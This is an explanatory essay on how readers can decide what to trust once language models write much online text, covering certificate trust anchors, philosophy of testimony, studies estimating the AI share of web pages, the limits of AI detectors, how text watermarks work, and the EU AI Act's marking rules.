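# Where trust anchors come from when machines write most online text

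## What a trust anchor is and why machine-written text puts it in question

A trust anchor is a source, key or record that someone accepts without further proof and uses as a basis for trusting other things. The term comes from computer security, where it means the starting point of a chain of digital signatures, but it also applies to ordinary reading. Someone who believes a report because it appeared in a newspaper they have read for years is treating the newspaper as an anchor. Language models now write between a third and a half of new web pages, by current estimates. Some of the cues that readers rely on, such as careful prose or the agreement of many websites, now take almost no effort to produce.

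### Keys, certificates and roots

When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to check that the computer it has reached belongs to the bank. The site has a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and it publishes the public key so that anyone can check them. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key, but not who the sender is, since a fraudster can generate a pair of keys as easily as a bank can.

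A certificate fills that gap. It is a short file that ties a name to a public key, and it carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such ties. To check that signature, the browser needs the authority's own public key, which arrives in another certificate signed by another authority, and so on. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper, 2005) describes how software follows this path to a single trust anchor. In a browser, the anchor is a root certificate that the maker of the browser or operating system has already put on the computer. No other authority vouches for the root. If the chain reaches it, the browser accepts the site, and otherwise the user sees a warning.

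*DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* (Abley, Schlyter and colleagues, 2025) defines a trust anchor as an entity "for which trust is assumed and not derived". It adds that the decision to trust the anchor is made outside the system that relies on it. The paper's example is the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Software that checks signed entries in the directory needs the directory's root key, which the body that manages the root publishes in a file on its website. A cautious operator can check the download against the website's own certificate, which depends on a different trust anchor. Software vendors also compare their copies of the file informally. The last step is therefore a judgement by people, even in a system that consists almost entirely of cryptography, and each operator may accept or refuse the key under whatever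 policy it likes.

### Why belief needs anchors too

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what people learn from what others say or write. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree it may be the only way to get anything like the breadth of knowledge people credit themselves with. For example, nobody has personally checked the distance to the sun, the date of the Battle of Hastings and the side effects of aspirin.

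Checking the sources instead of the facts does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an argument that goes back to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. A listener asks Bill to confirm that Alice speaks the truth, then asks Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable. Carly's reliability rests either on Alice or Bill, which is circular, or on a fourth person, whose reliability also has to be confirmed, and so on without end. Either way, the result is like a certificate chain without a root. At some point the listener has to accept something on grounds other than another person's word, or simply accept it, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about which it should be.

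The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that our confidence in witnesses comes from nothing but "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". People have found that memory is fairly retentive, that others are commonly inclined to tell the truth, and that they feel shame when caught lying. If experience had not shown this, we would place no confidence in testimony at all. Hume thought listeners should grow suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak either hesitantly or too vehemently. For the most extraordinary claims, he wanted witnesses with a reputation and a great deal to lose.

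*Refining Reid's principle of credulity* summarises the view of Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid that people have a powerful innate tendency to accept what others tell them. The tendency is unlimited in children, and adults learn to restrain it. Reid compared testimony to perception. We rely on our eyes without first proving that they are reliable, and he thought we have similar grounds for relying on one another. Coady reached a related conclusion in 1992, that testimony must be a basic source of knowledge, alongside perception and memory, and that a hearer may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. He argued that to verify testimony in general, a person would have to confirm for themselves a great many facts of history, medicine and biology, which no one has the time or the means to do.

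Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, called this presumptive right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agreed with Coady that no one could show, without relying on testimony, that testimony in general is reliable, since children acquire their language and their whole picture of the world by trusting others. But she denied that anyone needs to show it. A hearer needs only enough evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this matter on this occasion, and such evidence is often available, for example in the track record of a friend whose statements the hearer has repeatedly checked. As a first approximation, Fricker took trustworthiness to mean that if the speaker were to assert something, it would be true. This is a property of the speaker, and a reader who credits a source for a claim the reader already knows is true has learned nothing from the source.

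Fricker's position is most open to objection in its demand that hearers constantly watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, drew on psychological research into lie detection and concluded that people who monitor speakers do about as well as people who trust blindly. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that social norms keep most speakers honest most of the time, so a hearer who accepts everything will mostly end up with true beliefs, and that monitoring works only where blind trust would work too. If Herbert is right, defenders of monitoring need a reason for it other than reliability.

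In an example Herbert takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Polyanna believes whatever anyone tells her. Her beliefs are mostly true among honest people, but she would believe liars just as readily, so her habit is safe only while the people around her are honest.

AI text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited. The category is broad and includes a lot of harmless, accurate writing.

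The arguments for trusting by default all depend on facts about human speakers. In Herbert's account, the philosopher Tyler Burge held that readers have a right to accept a message that is intelligible and presented as true, because it presumably comes from a rational source. A language model's output is intelligible and has the form of an assertion even when no person has considered whether it is true. Shame and social norms affect that output only through the people who run the model or publish what it writes. These differences don't make the output false, but they mean that a default based on how people behave needs a new justification for machines. The obvious candidate is a record of accuracy, which Hume would have asked for.

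### Choosing between experts

Default trust gives no help when two sources contradict each other, since the reader cannot believe both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what evidence a layperson could have for preferring one professed expert to another, and listed five kinds:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- the agreement of other experts
- the judgement of those who assess experts, including formal credentials
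- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

It is hard for a layperson to judge experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises depend on specialist knowledge. Goldman thought a layperson could still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. A quick and smooth reply is much weaker evidence, and he warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are because of their "stylistic polish". People could buy such polish long before language models made it cheaper.

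Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, but asked how someone who knows nothing of a field can tell whether an expert has been right. He answered that a layperson may be able to settle a question later that they can't settle now. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some method that others lack. On his account, if experts with a proven record train or vouch for others, a layperson can reasonably trust those people too. A chain of credentials thus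 ends in a track record that outsiders could check, and a root certificate has no equivalent.

Machine-written text affects the five kinds of evidence unevenly. Arguments and expressions of agreement consist of text, so a model can produce them in bulk. Credentials and track records belong to a person or organisation, and they keep their value as long as the reader can tell that the text came from that person or organisation. A biography at the end of an article does not establish this, because a model can write the biography too.

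### Origin, identity and truth

Suppose a web page gives advice on taking a common painkiller with blood-pressure tablets. A reader might ask whether a pharmacist or a language model wrote it (a question of origin), whether the hospital named at the top of the page really published it (identity), and whether the advice is correct (truth).

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The hospital may have published a model's draft that is correct, or a page that a pharmacist wrote alone and got wrong. A fraudster can register a domain name that closely resembles the hospital's and get a valid certificate for it, because the certificate ties a key to a name and is not evidence that the name's holder is honest.

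Security engineers limit what a trust anchor can vouch for. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) describes an anchor as a public key together with data that restricts the kinds of information or action for which it is authoritative. Readers have no such restriction, and can easily move from "a person wrote this" to "someone stands behind this" to "this is true". This did less harm when writing took effort, because someone who took the trouble to write a careful page about drug interactions often did know something about them.

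### What cheap fluent text destroys

The loss can be put in numbers. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose 80% of competent sources write carefully and only 20% of incompetent ones do. Competent sources are then four times as likely to write carefully, so a reader who began with even odds and sees careful prose now has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, that the source is competent. If writing tools improve until incompetent sources write carefully just as often, careful prose no longer helps the reader tell them apart.

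| Competent sources with careful prose | Other sources with careful prose | Likelihood ratio | Chance of competence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the reader learns nothing from the prose. The figures are only illustrative, but the result holds for any cue that everyone can produce equally well. No source in the table has become less competent, but the reader can no longer tell the sources apart by their prose.

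A flood of new pages can also do harm by lowering the probability that a source is competent before the reader considers its prose. Suppose only one source in five is competent. If competent sources are four times as likely as others to produce careful prose, seeing careful prose raises that probability from 20% to 50%. If both kinds of source are equally likely to produce it, the probability stays at 20%.

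Agreement between sources suffers in a different way. Take two reports of the same event, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, meaning that their errors do not share a cause, the ratios multiply to 16. Even odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second report merely copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman gives the general rule. Where X and Y are two reports that a claim H is true, their combined ratio is

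[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The right-hand bracket measures what the second report adds once the reader has the first. A blind follower repeats X whether H is true or false, so both probabilities are 1, the bracket equals 1, and the second report adds nothing. Someone who repeats X only 40% of the time, regardless of whether H is true, also adds nothing, because the two probabilities are still equal and cancel. Goldman's examples of blind following are a guru's disciples and the spread of a rumour.

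A source that sometimes copies another adds more evidence than a pure copy but less than an independent report. Suppose each source, working alone, reports H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the second source copies the first half the time. Once the first has reported H, the second will do so 90% of the time if H is true and 60% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 1.5, so the two reports together favor H by 6 to 1. A hundred copies of one report have a ratio of only 4, while three independent reports on the other side have a ratio of 64, so a reader who just counts reports will favor the side with weaker evidence.

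Readers have always found it hard to judge whether sources are independent. Goldman noted that experts in one field commonly draw on the same third party even when they do not influence each other. Different wording used to be a modest clue that two writers had at least done separate work. A language model can now word one claim a hundred ways in minutes, and separate models may make the same mistakes. Still, a second source that starts from the first can add evidence if it would have rejected the claim had it been false. Goldman's example is a person who listens to another's reasons, looks for flaws the other missed, and agrees only after ruling them out.

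Proposals for repairing the damage differ in which of the three questions they answer and whom they rely on for the answer. One is to watermark machine text by putting a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can read with a secret key. Another is for publishers to sign what they release using Content Credentials (C2PA), an open standard that relies on certificates much as websites do. Personhood credentials would let writers prove that they are real and distinct people without revealing who they are. Some people would rather rely on newspapers, journals and other institutions that lose standing when readers catch them in an error. Others expect AI assistants, the chatbots and search tools that answer questions directly, to do the checking for readers. Still others think nothing new is needed, because readers can go on judging sources as they did before.

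## How much online text is written by machines

Language models have not yet written most of the text on the web. Estimates of a third to a half cover only new pages. About a quarter of all the pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI text. Nobody can count AI text directly, because most of it carries no label. Researchers rely on AI detectors, programs that estimate from a text's style whether a language model wrote it. The researchers' results depend on which pages they sample and how they handle the detectors' mistakes.

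### Four measurements

In the largest study so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that a nonprofit builds by scanning the web roughly once a month. The sample includes pages in every language from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026, but leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 scan contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

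The growth has been uneven. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a site and how important those sites are. In the most linked group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least linked. The two least linked groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. AI text was also far more common on .com sites (29.5%) than on American university and government sites (about 6% each). A reader who mostly visits the sites of well-known institutions therefore sees less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

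Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many of the other pages were older than ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages with a publication date after that day, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry such a date in their code, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to Pew's methodology page.

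For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled only new English pages, those the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram v3, a commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

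The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) covers 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Graphite counted an article as primarily AI-generated if a detector attributed most of it to AI, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. The share of such articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

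| Study | Pages counted | Date | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, every language | August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | Open Pangram, raw count | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram, raw count | 35% |
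| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3, raw count | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | Average of three | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

The biggest difference is between all pages and new ones. The web holds decades of older writing, so the share of AI text among all pages lags behind that among new pages. Suppose 10% of an archive is AI text, and each year new pages replace a fifth of it. If half of the new pages are AI text, the total rises to 18% after one year and about 24% after two, even though the share among new pages stays the same. Graphite's plateau is therefore compatible with the continuing rise that Visokay and colleagues found. The two studies also cover different material, since Graphite counted only articles and lists, and much of the web is other material, such as shop pages and business listings.

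Estimates also depend on how studies define machine-written text. Most of these studies count edited text along with generated text, so a person who asked a chatbot to tidy a paragraph can be counted the same way as a company that publishes thousands of pages nobody has read. Graphite counts an article only if most of it looks like AI, which excludes some lightly edited work. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a news report on an earlier Graphite study, quotes the computer scientist Stefano Soatto calling the relationship between human and machine writing "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". Researchers told Axios that a definitive count is impossible with current tools and definitions.

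All four studies also miss large parts of the internet. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or inside apps, so it excludes most of the big social platforms. Some publishers with paywalls also block its crawler, and since people presumably write most of what those publishers sell, the archive may underrepresent human writing.

Visokay and colleagues found a share of 32.8% for English-only pages, while Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found 10% for English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and one of the same detectors. Part of the difference arises because Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped very short pages. They estimate that without this step the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe that range as bracketing Pew's result, but 10% falls below it, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

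### How detectors work and how to correct for their errors

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a classifier, a small language model trained further on labelled examples to tell human, AI-edited and AI-generated text apart. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, because AI-generated text tends to use more predictable words than human writing. An unusual topic can make any text surprising, so Binoculars divides this measure by how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model.

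Readers can see some of the patterns themselves. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent pages as in 2023, and that words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled in frequency. People use these too, and Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research in Oxford, notes that models learned such habits from human writing or from the human reviewers who helped refine them.

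Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of any collection therefore mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a standard correction, named after the statisticians Rogan and Gladen:

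true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true share is 0.08 / 0.88, or 9.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 91 would contain AI text and the detector would catch 82 of them. It would also flag 18 of the 909 human pages, for a total of 100 flagged pages.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the same 10% would imply a true share of 5.9%.

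Hardly any pages from before 2022 can contain AI text, so nearly all the pages a detector flags among them are false alarms. Visokay and colleagues had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. The same detector flagged only about 1% of pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, so the cut-off and the way the text is prepared affect the false alarm rate.

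The share of AI text that detectors miss is harder to measure, because researchers need examples whose origin they know. Open Pangram caught 72% of fully generated English texts in one large test collection, but only 36% of generated texts in other languages. Graphite reports that its three detectors missed fewer than 2% of generated articles on average, but it tested only unedited articles that a model wrote from a short summary, not drafts that a person had revised.

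Applying the formula to Pew's 10%, with a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.72, gives about 13%. These error rates are rough because they come from different tests, but they suggest that correcting the raw count would close only a small part of the gap with Visokay and colleagues' figure.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the correction, with separate false-alarm rates for different kinds of page. They also allowed the detectors' accuracy to change once after 2021, as newer models and new kinds of page appeared. Across 15 versions of this model, the estimate for August 2026 was between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they assumed no change in accuracy, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

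In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate vary freely from month to month, the final estimate fell anywhere between 9% and 22%, and AI text appeared to decline towards the end. The data could not separate a real rise in AI text from a rise in false alarms. The headline figure therefore depends on the assumption that the false-alarm rate changed only once, as does the recent acceleration to some extent.

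### Why a flag on one page is weaker evidence

In the example above, 82 of the 100 flagged pages contained AI text, and the other 18 were human work. Suppose someone uses the same detector on 10,000 pages from a group of government sites where only 1% of pages contain AI text. It would correctly flag 90 pages and wrongly flag 198, so a flagged page would have only a 31% chance of containing AI text.

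The detector's likelihood ratio is 45 (0.90 / 0.02) in both cases, but the starting odds that a page is machine-written are much lower on the government sites. A researcher can correct the total for a large collection by subtracting the expected number of false alarms, but this doesn't show whether any particular page was a false alarm.

Pew compared Open Pangram with a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, on about 62,000 pages. The two gave the same verdict on 96% of the pages, but much of that agreement was on pages that neither flagged. They scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

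A writer trying to avoid detection can also make the error rates much worse. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication about digital deception, noticed that Pangram performed poorly on rhyming, repetitive or archaic text. He generated 588 samples with these features, and Pangram labelled 86% of them as human. He told the Reuters Institute that the tool is probably solid at scale, but that he is "extremely worried about it being used in individual cases".

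Visokay and colleagues describe a case from October 2026, when the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing began to investigate the story that had won. According to a journalist's report, a commercial detector had attributed almost the entire story to AI. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the study appeared. A watermark would give firmer evidence of origin than a guess based on style.

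### The forecast of 90% by 2026

These measurements are well below a forecast that journalists have repeated for years, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The figure appeared in *Facing reality?*, a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that pass as real). Europol wrote that "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated", and attributed the estimate to "experts". According to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*, Europol published the report on 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

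Europol's wording became firmer as others repeated it. An article by Maggie Harrison quoted the sentence in full, but its headline was that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". The original also covered more than text, because Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI, which includes images, sound and video.

People who worked on synthetic video were making similar forecasts. The broadcaster Nina Schick, author of a book on deepfakes, cited experts who expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and called the estimate ambitious. Riparbelli (2025), in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He runs Synthesia, which sells AI video, and concedes that the current share is hard to measure. Europol's figure may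 have come from forecasts like these, though no direct link has been established. Studies of text can't settle a forecast about all media, but they don't support the common version of it, that machines write nearly everything online.

### What AI text has done to the web so far

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had changed as AI text spread. They wrote six statements about the effects of AI text and asked American adults whether they agreed, with about 300 people answering each one. They then chose a measure for each statement that they could apply to their monthly samples of new pages, and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text.

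| As AI text becomes more common | Public agreement | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and viewpoints become less varied | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Factual errors become more frequent | 75.1% | Share of claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
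| Articles link less to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Texts become longer but say less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in short strings of letters | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Dolezal and colleagues counted results with p-values below 0.05 as significant, and only the findings on variety and tone met that threshold. Both would also meet the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for six tests run at once.

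Most respondents believed all six statements. Those who rarely used AI, or who took a negative view of its effects on society, were more likely to agree. (The published answers on factual errors add up to 110%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

A direct comparison of AI pages with other pages also found less variety and a more positive tone among the AI pages. The average similarity in meaning between two AI pages was 0.070, against 0.053 for other pages. That is a third higher, but identical meaning would score 1, so the pages were still mostly about different things. The difference in tone was larger, with an average positive score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. However, the detector sorts pages by their style, so if cheerful writing makes a page more likely to be flagged as AI, some of the difference in tone comes from the sorting.

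The result on factual accuracy deserves more notice than it has attracted, but it is weak evidence because the sample was small. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each article, and human checkers searched for evidence for or against them. Fifty checkers reviewed five articles each, and some articles went to more than one checker, so the sample averaged fewer than eight articles and 40 claims a month over 33 months.

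Suppose human pages get 5% of such claims wrong and AI pages get 10% wrong. As AI text grew from nothing to 35% of new pages, the overall error rate would rise by less than two percentage points. With so few claims, the monthly figure would vary by about three and a half points by chance, so the study would probably miss an AI error rate twice the human one. If AI pages got 40% wrong, the overall rate would rise by about 12 points, which the study would probably have detected. The result is therefore evidence against a collapse in accuracy by mid-2025, but not against a moderate decline.

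The test also gave every sampled page the same weight, regardless of how many people read it, and covered only English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words. It did not measure whether readers could still tell accurate pages from inaccurate ones, which can become harder even if average accuracy stays the same.

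## The case for marking machine text at the source

Anyone who measures AI text on the web has to guess its origin from its style. The company that runs a model knows which text the model produced, because the text is generated on the company's own computers. Supporters of marking argue that the company should add evidence of origin at that point, while the origin is still certain. The usual method is to watermark the model's word choices.

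The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out an early version of the case for marking machine text at OpenAI in 2022, before the company released ChatGPT. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he observed that most of the harmful uses of a language model he could think of depend on hiding the model's involvement. For example, a student might hand in a generated essay as their own work, or a propagandist might fill blogs with comments that seem to come from ordinary readers. A watermark makes the model's involvement harder to hide in all such cases, including ones the developer hasn't foreseen.

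A developer could instead store everything its model writes and search the store on request. Aaronson objected that the answers might reveal how other people had used the model. A search would also match text that anyone could have produced, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

AI detectors work without the developer's help, but they depend on machines writing differently from people. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that this difference may shrink as models improve, and that detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. A watermark works even if the model writes exactly as a person would.

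### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit as the next word, but "sugary" would not. The software normally uses an ordinary random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey". To add a watermark, it instead computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words.

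The result looks just as random to a reader. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation later and check whether the words in a text match it. They need only the text, not the user's request or the model's probabilities. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game goes on as usual, but anyone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can work out where they came from.

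In the simplest case of Aaronson's scheme, several tokens are equally likely to come next. The software uses the key and the neighbouring tokens to assign each candidate a secret number between 0 and 1, then picks the one with the highest. To test a text, the key holder adds up the numbers for its tokens, and the total is unusually high if the text is marked.

When the candidates are not equally likely, the software has to favour the more likely ones. It raises each candidate's secret number to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that candidate, and picks the largest result. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.8 and a secret number of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.2 and a secret number of 0.7. "Grey" scores 0.42 and "overcast" 0.17, so "grey" wins despite its lower secret number. Across all possible secret numbers, "grey" wins exactly 80% of the time, as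 it would without the watermark.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe, replaces this rule with a knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works as follows:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary three secret scores, one for each round. Each score is 0 or 1.
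3. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-round score goes through, and chance decides ties.
5. The four winners meet in the second round and the last two in the third, using the scores for those rounds. The final winner becomes the next token.

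The key holder tests a text by averaging all its tokens' scores. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running these directly would take more than a billion draws per token, so a faster version calculates how each round changes the probabilities. In their test on a small model, the watermark raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

### Whether a watermark makes the writing worse

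Xiang Li, lead author on the paper about OpenAI's later watermark, explained to China Science Daily how a watermark can add a pattern to text without changing a word's overall odds. In his example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold" (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). With half of the possible keys, "warm" has a 70% chance, and with the other half it has 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%.

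A real service uses a fixed key, though, so the choice in any one context is biased. Someone who asks the same question many times will therefore get answers that differ less from each other than they would without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues accepted some loss of variety, and they also describe a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

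Google tested the milder setting on its chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within what chance would produce. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

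The technology blogger John Gruber attacked Anthropic's watermark as a perversion of writing, and doubted that anyone could hide a signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that there is no original text for the watermark to spoil. Before the software picks a text at random, there are only many possible texts, nearly all about equally good. The watermark does change which of them a user gets, but Gruber's objection holds only if it favours worse ones, and nothing in the method does that. The Gemini test relied on thumbs-up ratings, which are a crude measure of prose, so it alone could not rule out a flaw that only a careful stylist would notice.

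### A worked example

A simplified, one-round watermark shows how much text a detector needs. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. In text written without the key, both scores are equally likely, so the average is 0.50.

Now suppose that at 40% of positions the model has a real choice between two equally good words, and the software picks the one with the higher score. At least one of the two scores 1 in three cases out of four, so these positions average 0.75. The other 60% still average 0.50:

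0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.60

Unmarked text can also reach 0.60 by chance, especially if it is short. The standard deviation measures how far an unmarked text's score typically strays from 0.50. For a text of n words it is 0.5 / √n, or 0.035 for 200 words. A score of 0.60 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations above 0.50 for a 200-word text, and 5.7 for an 800-word text.

The last column below shows how much marked text a detector would catch if its cut-off were set to flag at most 1% of unmarked text.

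| Length in words | Standard deviation | How far 0.60 lies above 0.50 | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 1.4 standard deviations | 15% |
| 200 | 0.035 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 96% |
| 800 | 0.018 | 5.7 | over 99.9% |

OpenAI's tests of its own, more elaborate watermark gave similar results. At the same false-alarm target, they detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones.

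The developer can set a much stricter cut-off for longer texts. At 800 words, a detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a million would still catch about 83% of marked ones. In the earlier example of government sites, an AI detector found 90 of the 100 AI pages but also wrongly flagged 198 others. If those 100 pages each held 800 marked words, the strict watermark test would find about 83 of them and almost certainly raise no false alarms. This low false-alarm rate is the strongest technical argument for watermarks. It follows from the arithmetic of the key, so it doesn't vary with the writer's style or first language, provided the software counts a repeated phrase only once.

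The same arithmetic explains why factual text is hard to identify. If only 10% of positions offer a choice, the average falls to 0.525, and a text needs 3,200 words to stand out as clearly as 200 words of ordinary prose. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark can't influence the choice of word. Anthropic expects code to carry a weaker watermark than most text for the same reason, while Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of room for one in places like variable names and spacing.

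Progress in AI may make machine text harder to mark at the source. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves fewer plausible words to choose from.

A proofread text has the same problem. If a person writes 800 words and a model corrects 40 of them, the average would be only 0.5125, even if every correction involved a real choice. That is 0.7 standard deviations above 0.50, too little for a detector to distinguish from chance.

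### What European law requires

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years and did not use it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported in 2024 that the technology had been ready for nearly a year, and that almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if the company introduced it. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders worried that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't mark its text. If only one developer marks its text, it risks losing customers, while the benefit goes mostly to teachers, editors and readers elsewhere. Aaronson had hoped that California would require all developers to mark their text, but the state's law covers only sound and pictures.

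Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must visibly label AI text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to the draft guidelines she summarises, ordinary editing such as spellchecking generally falls outside the rules.

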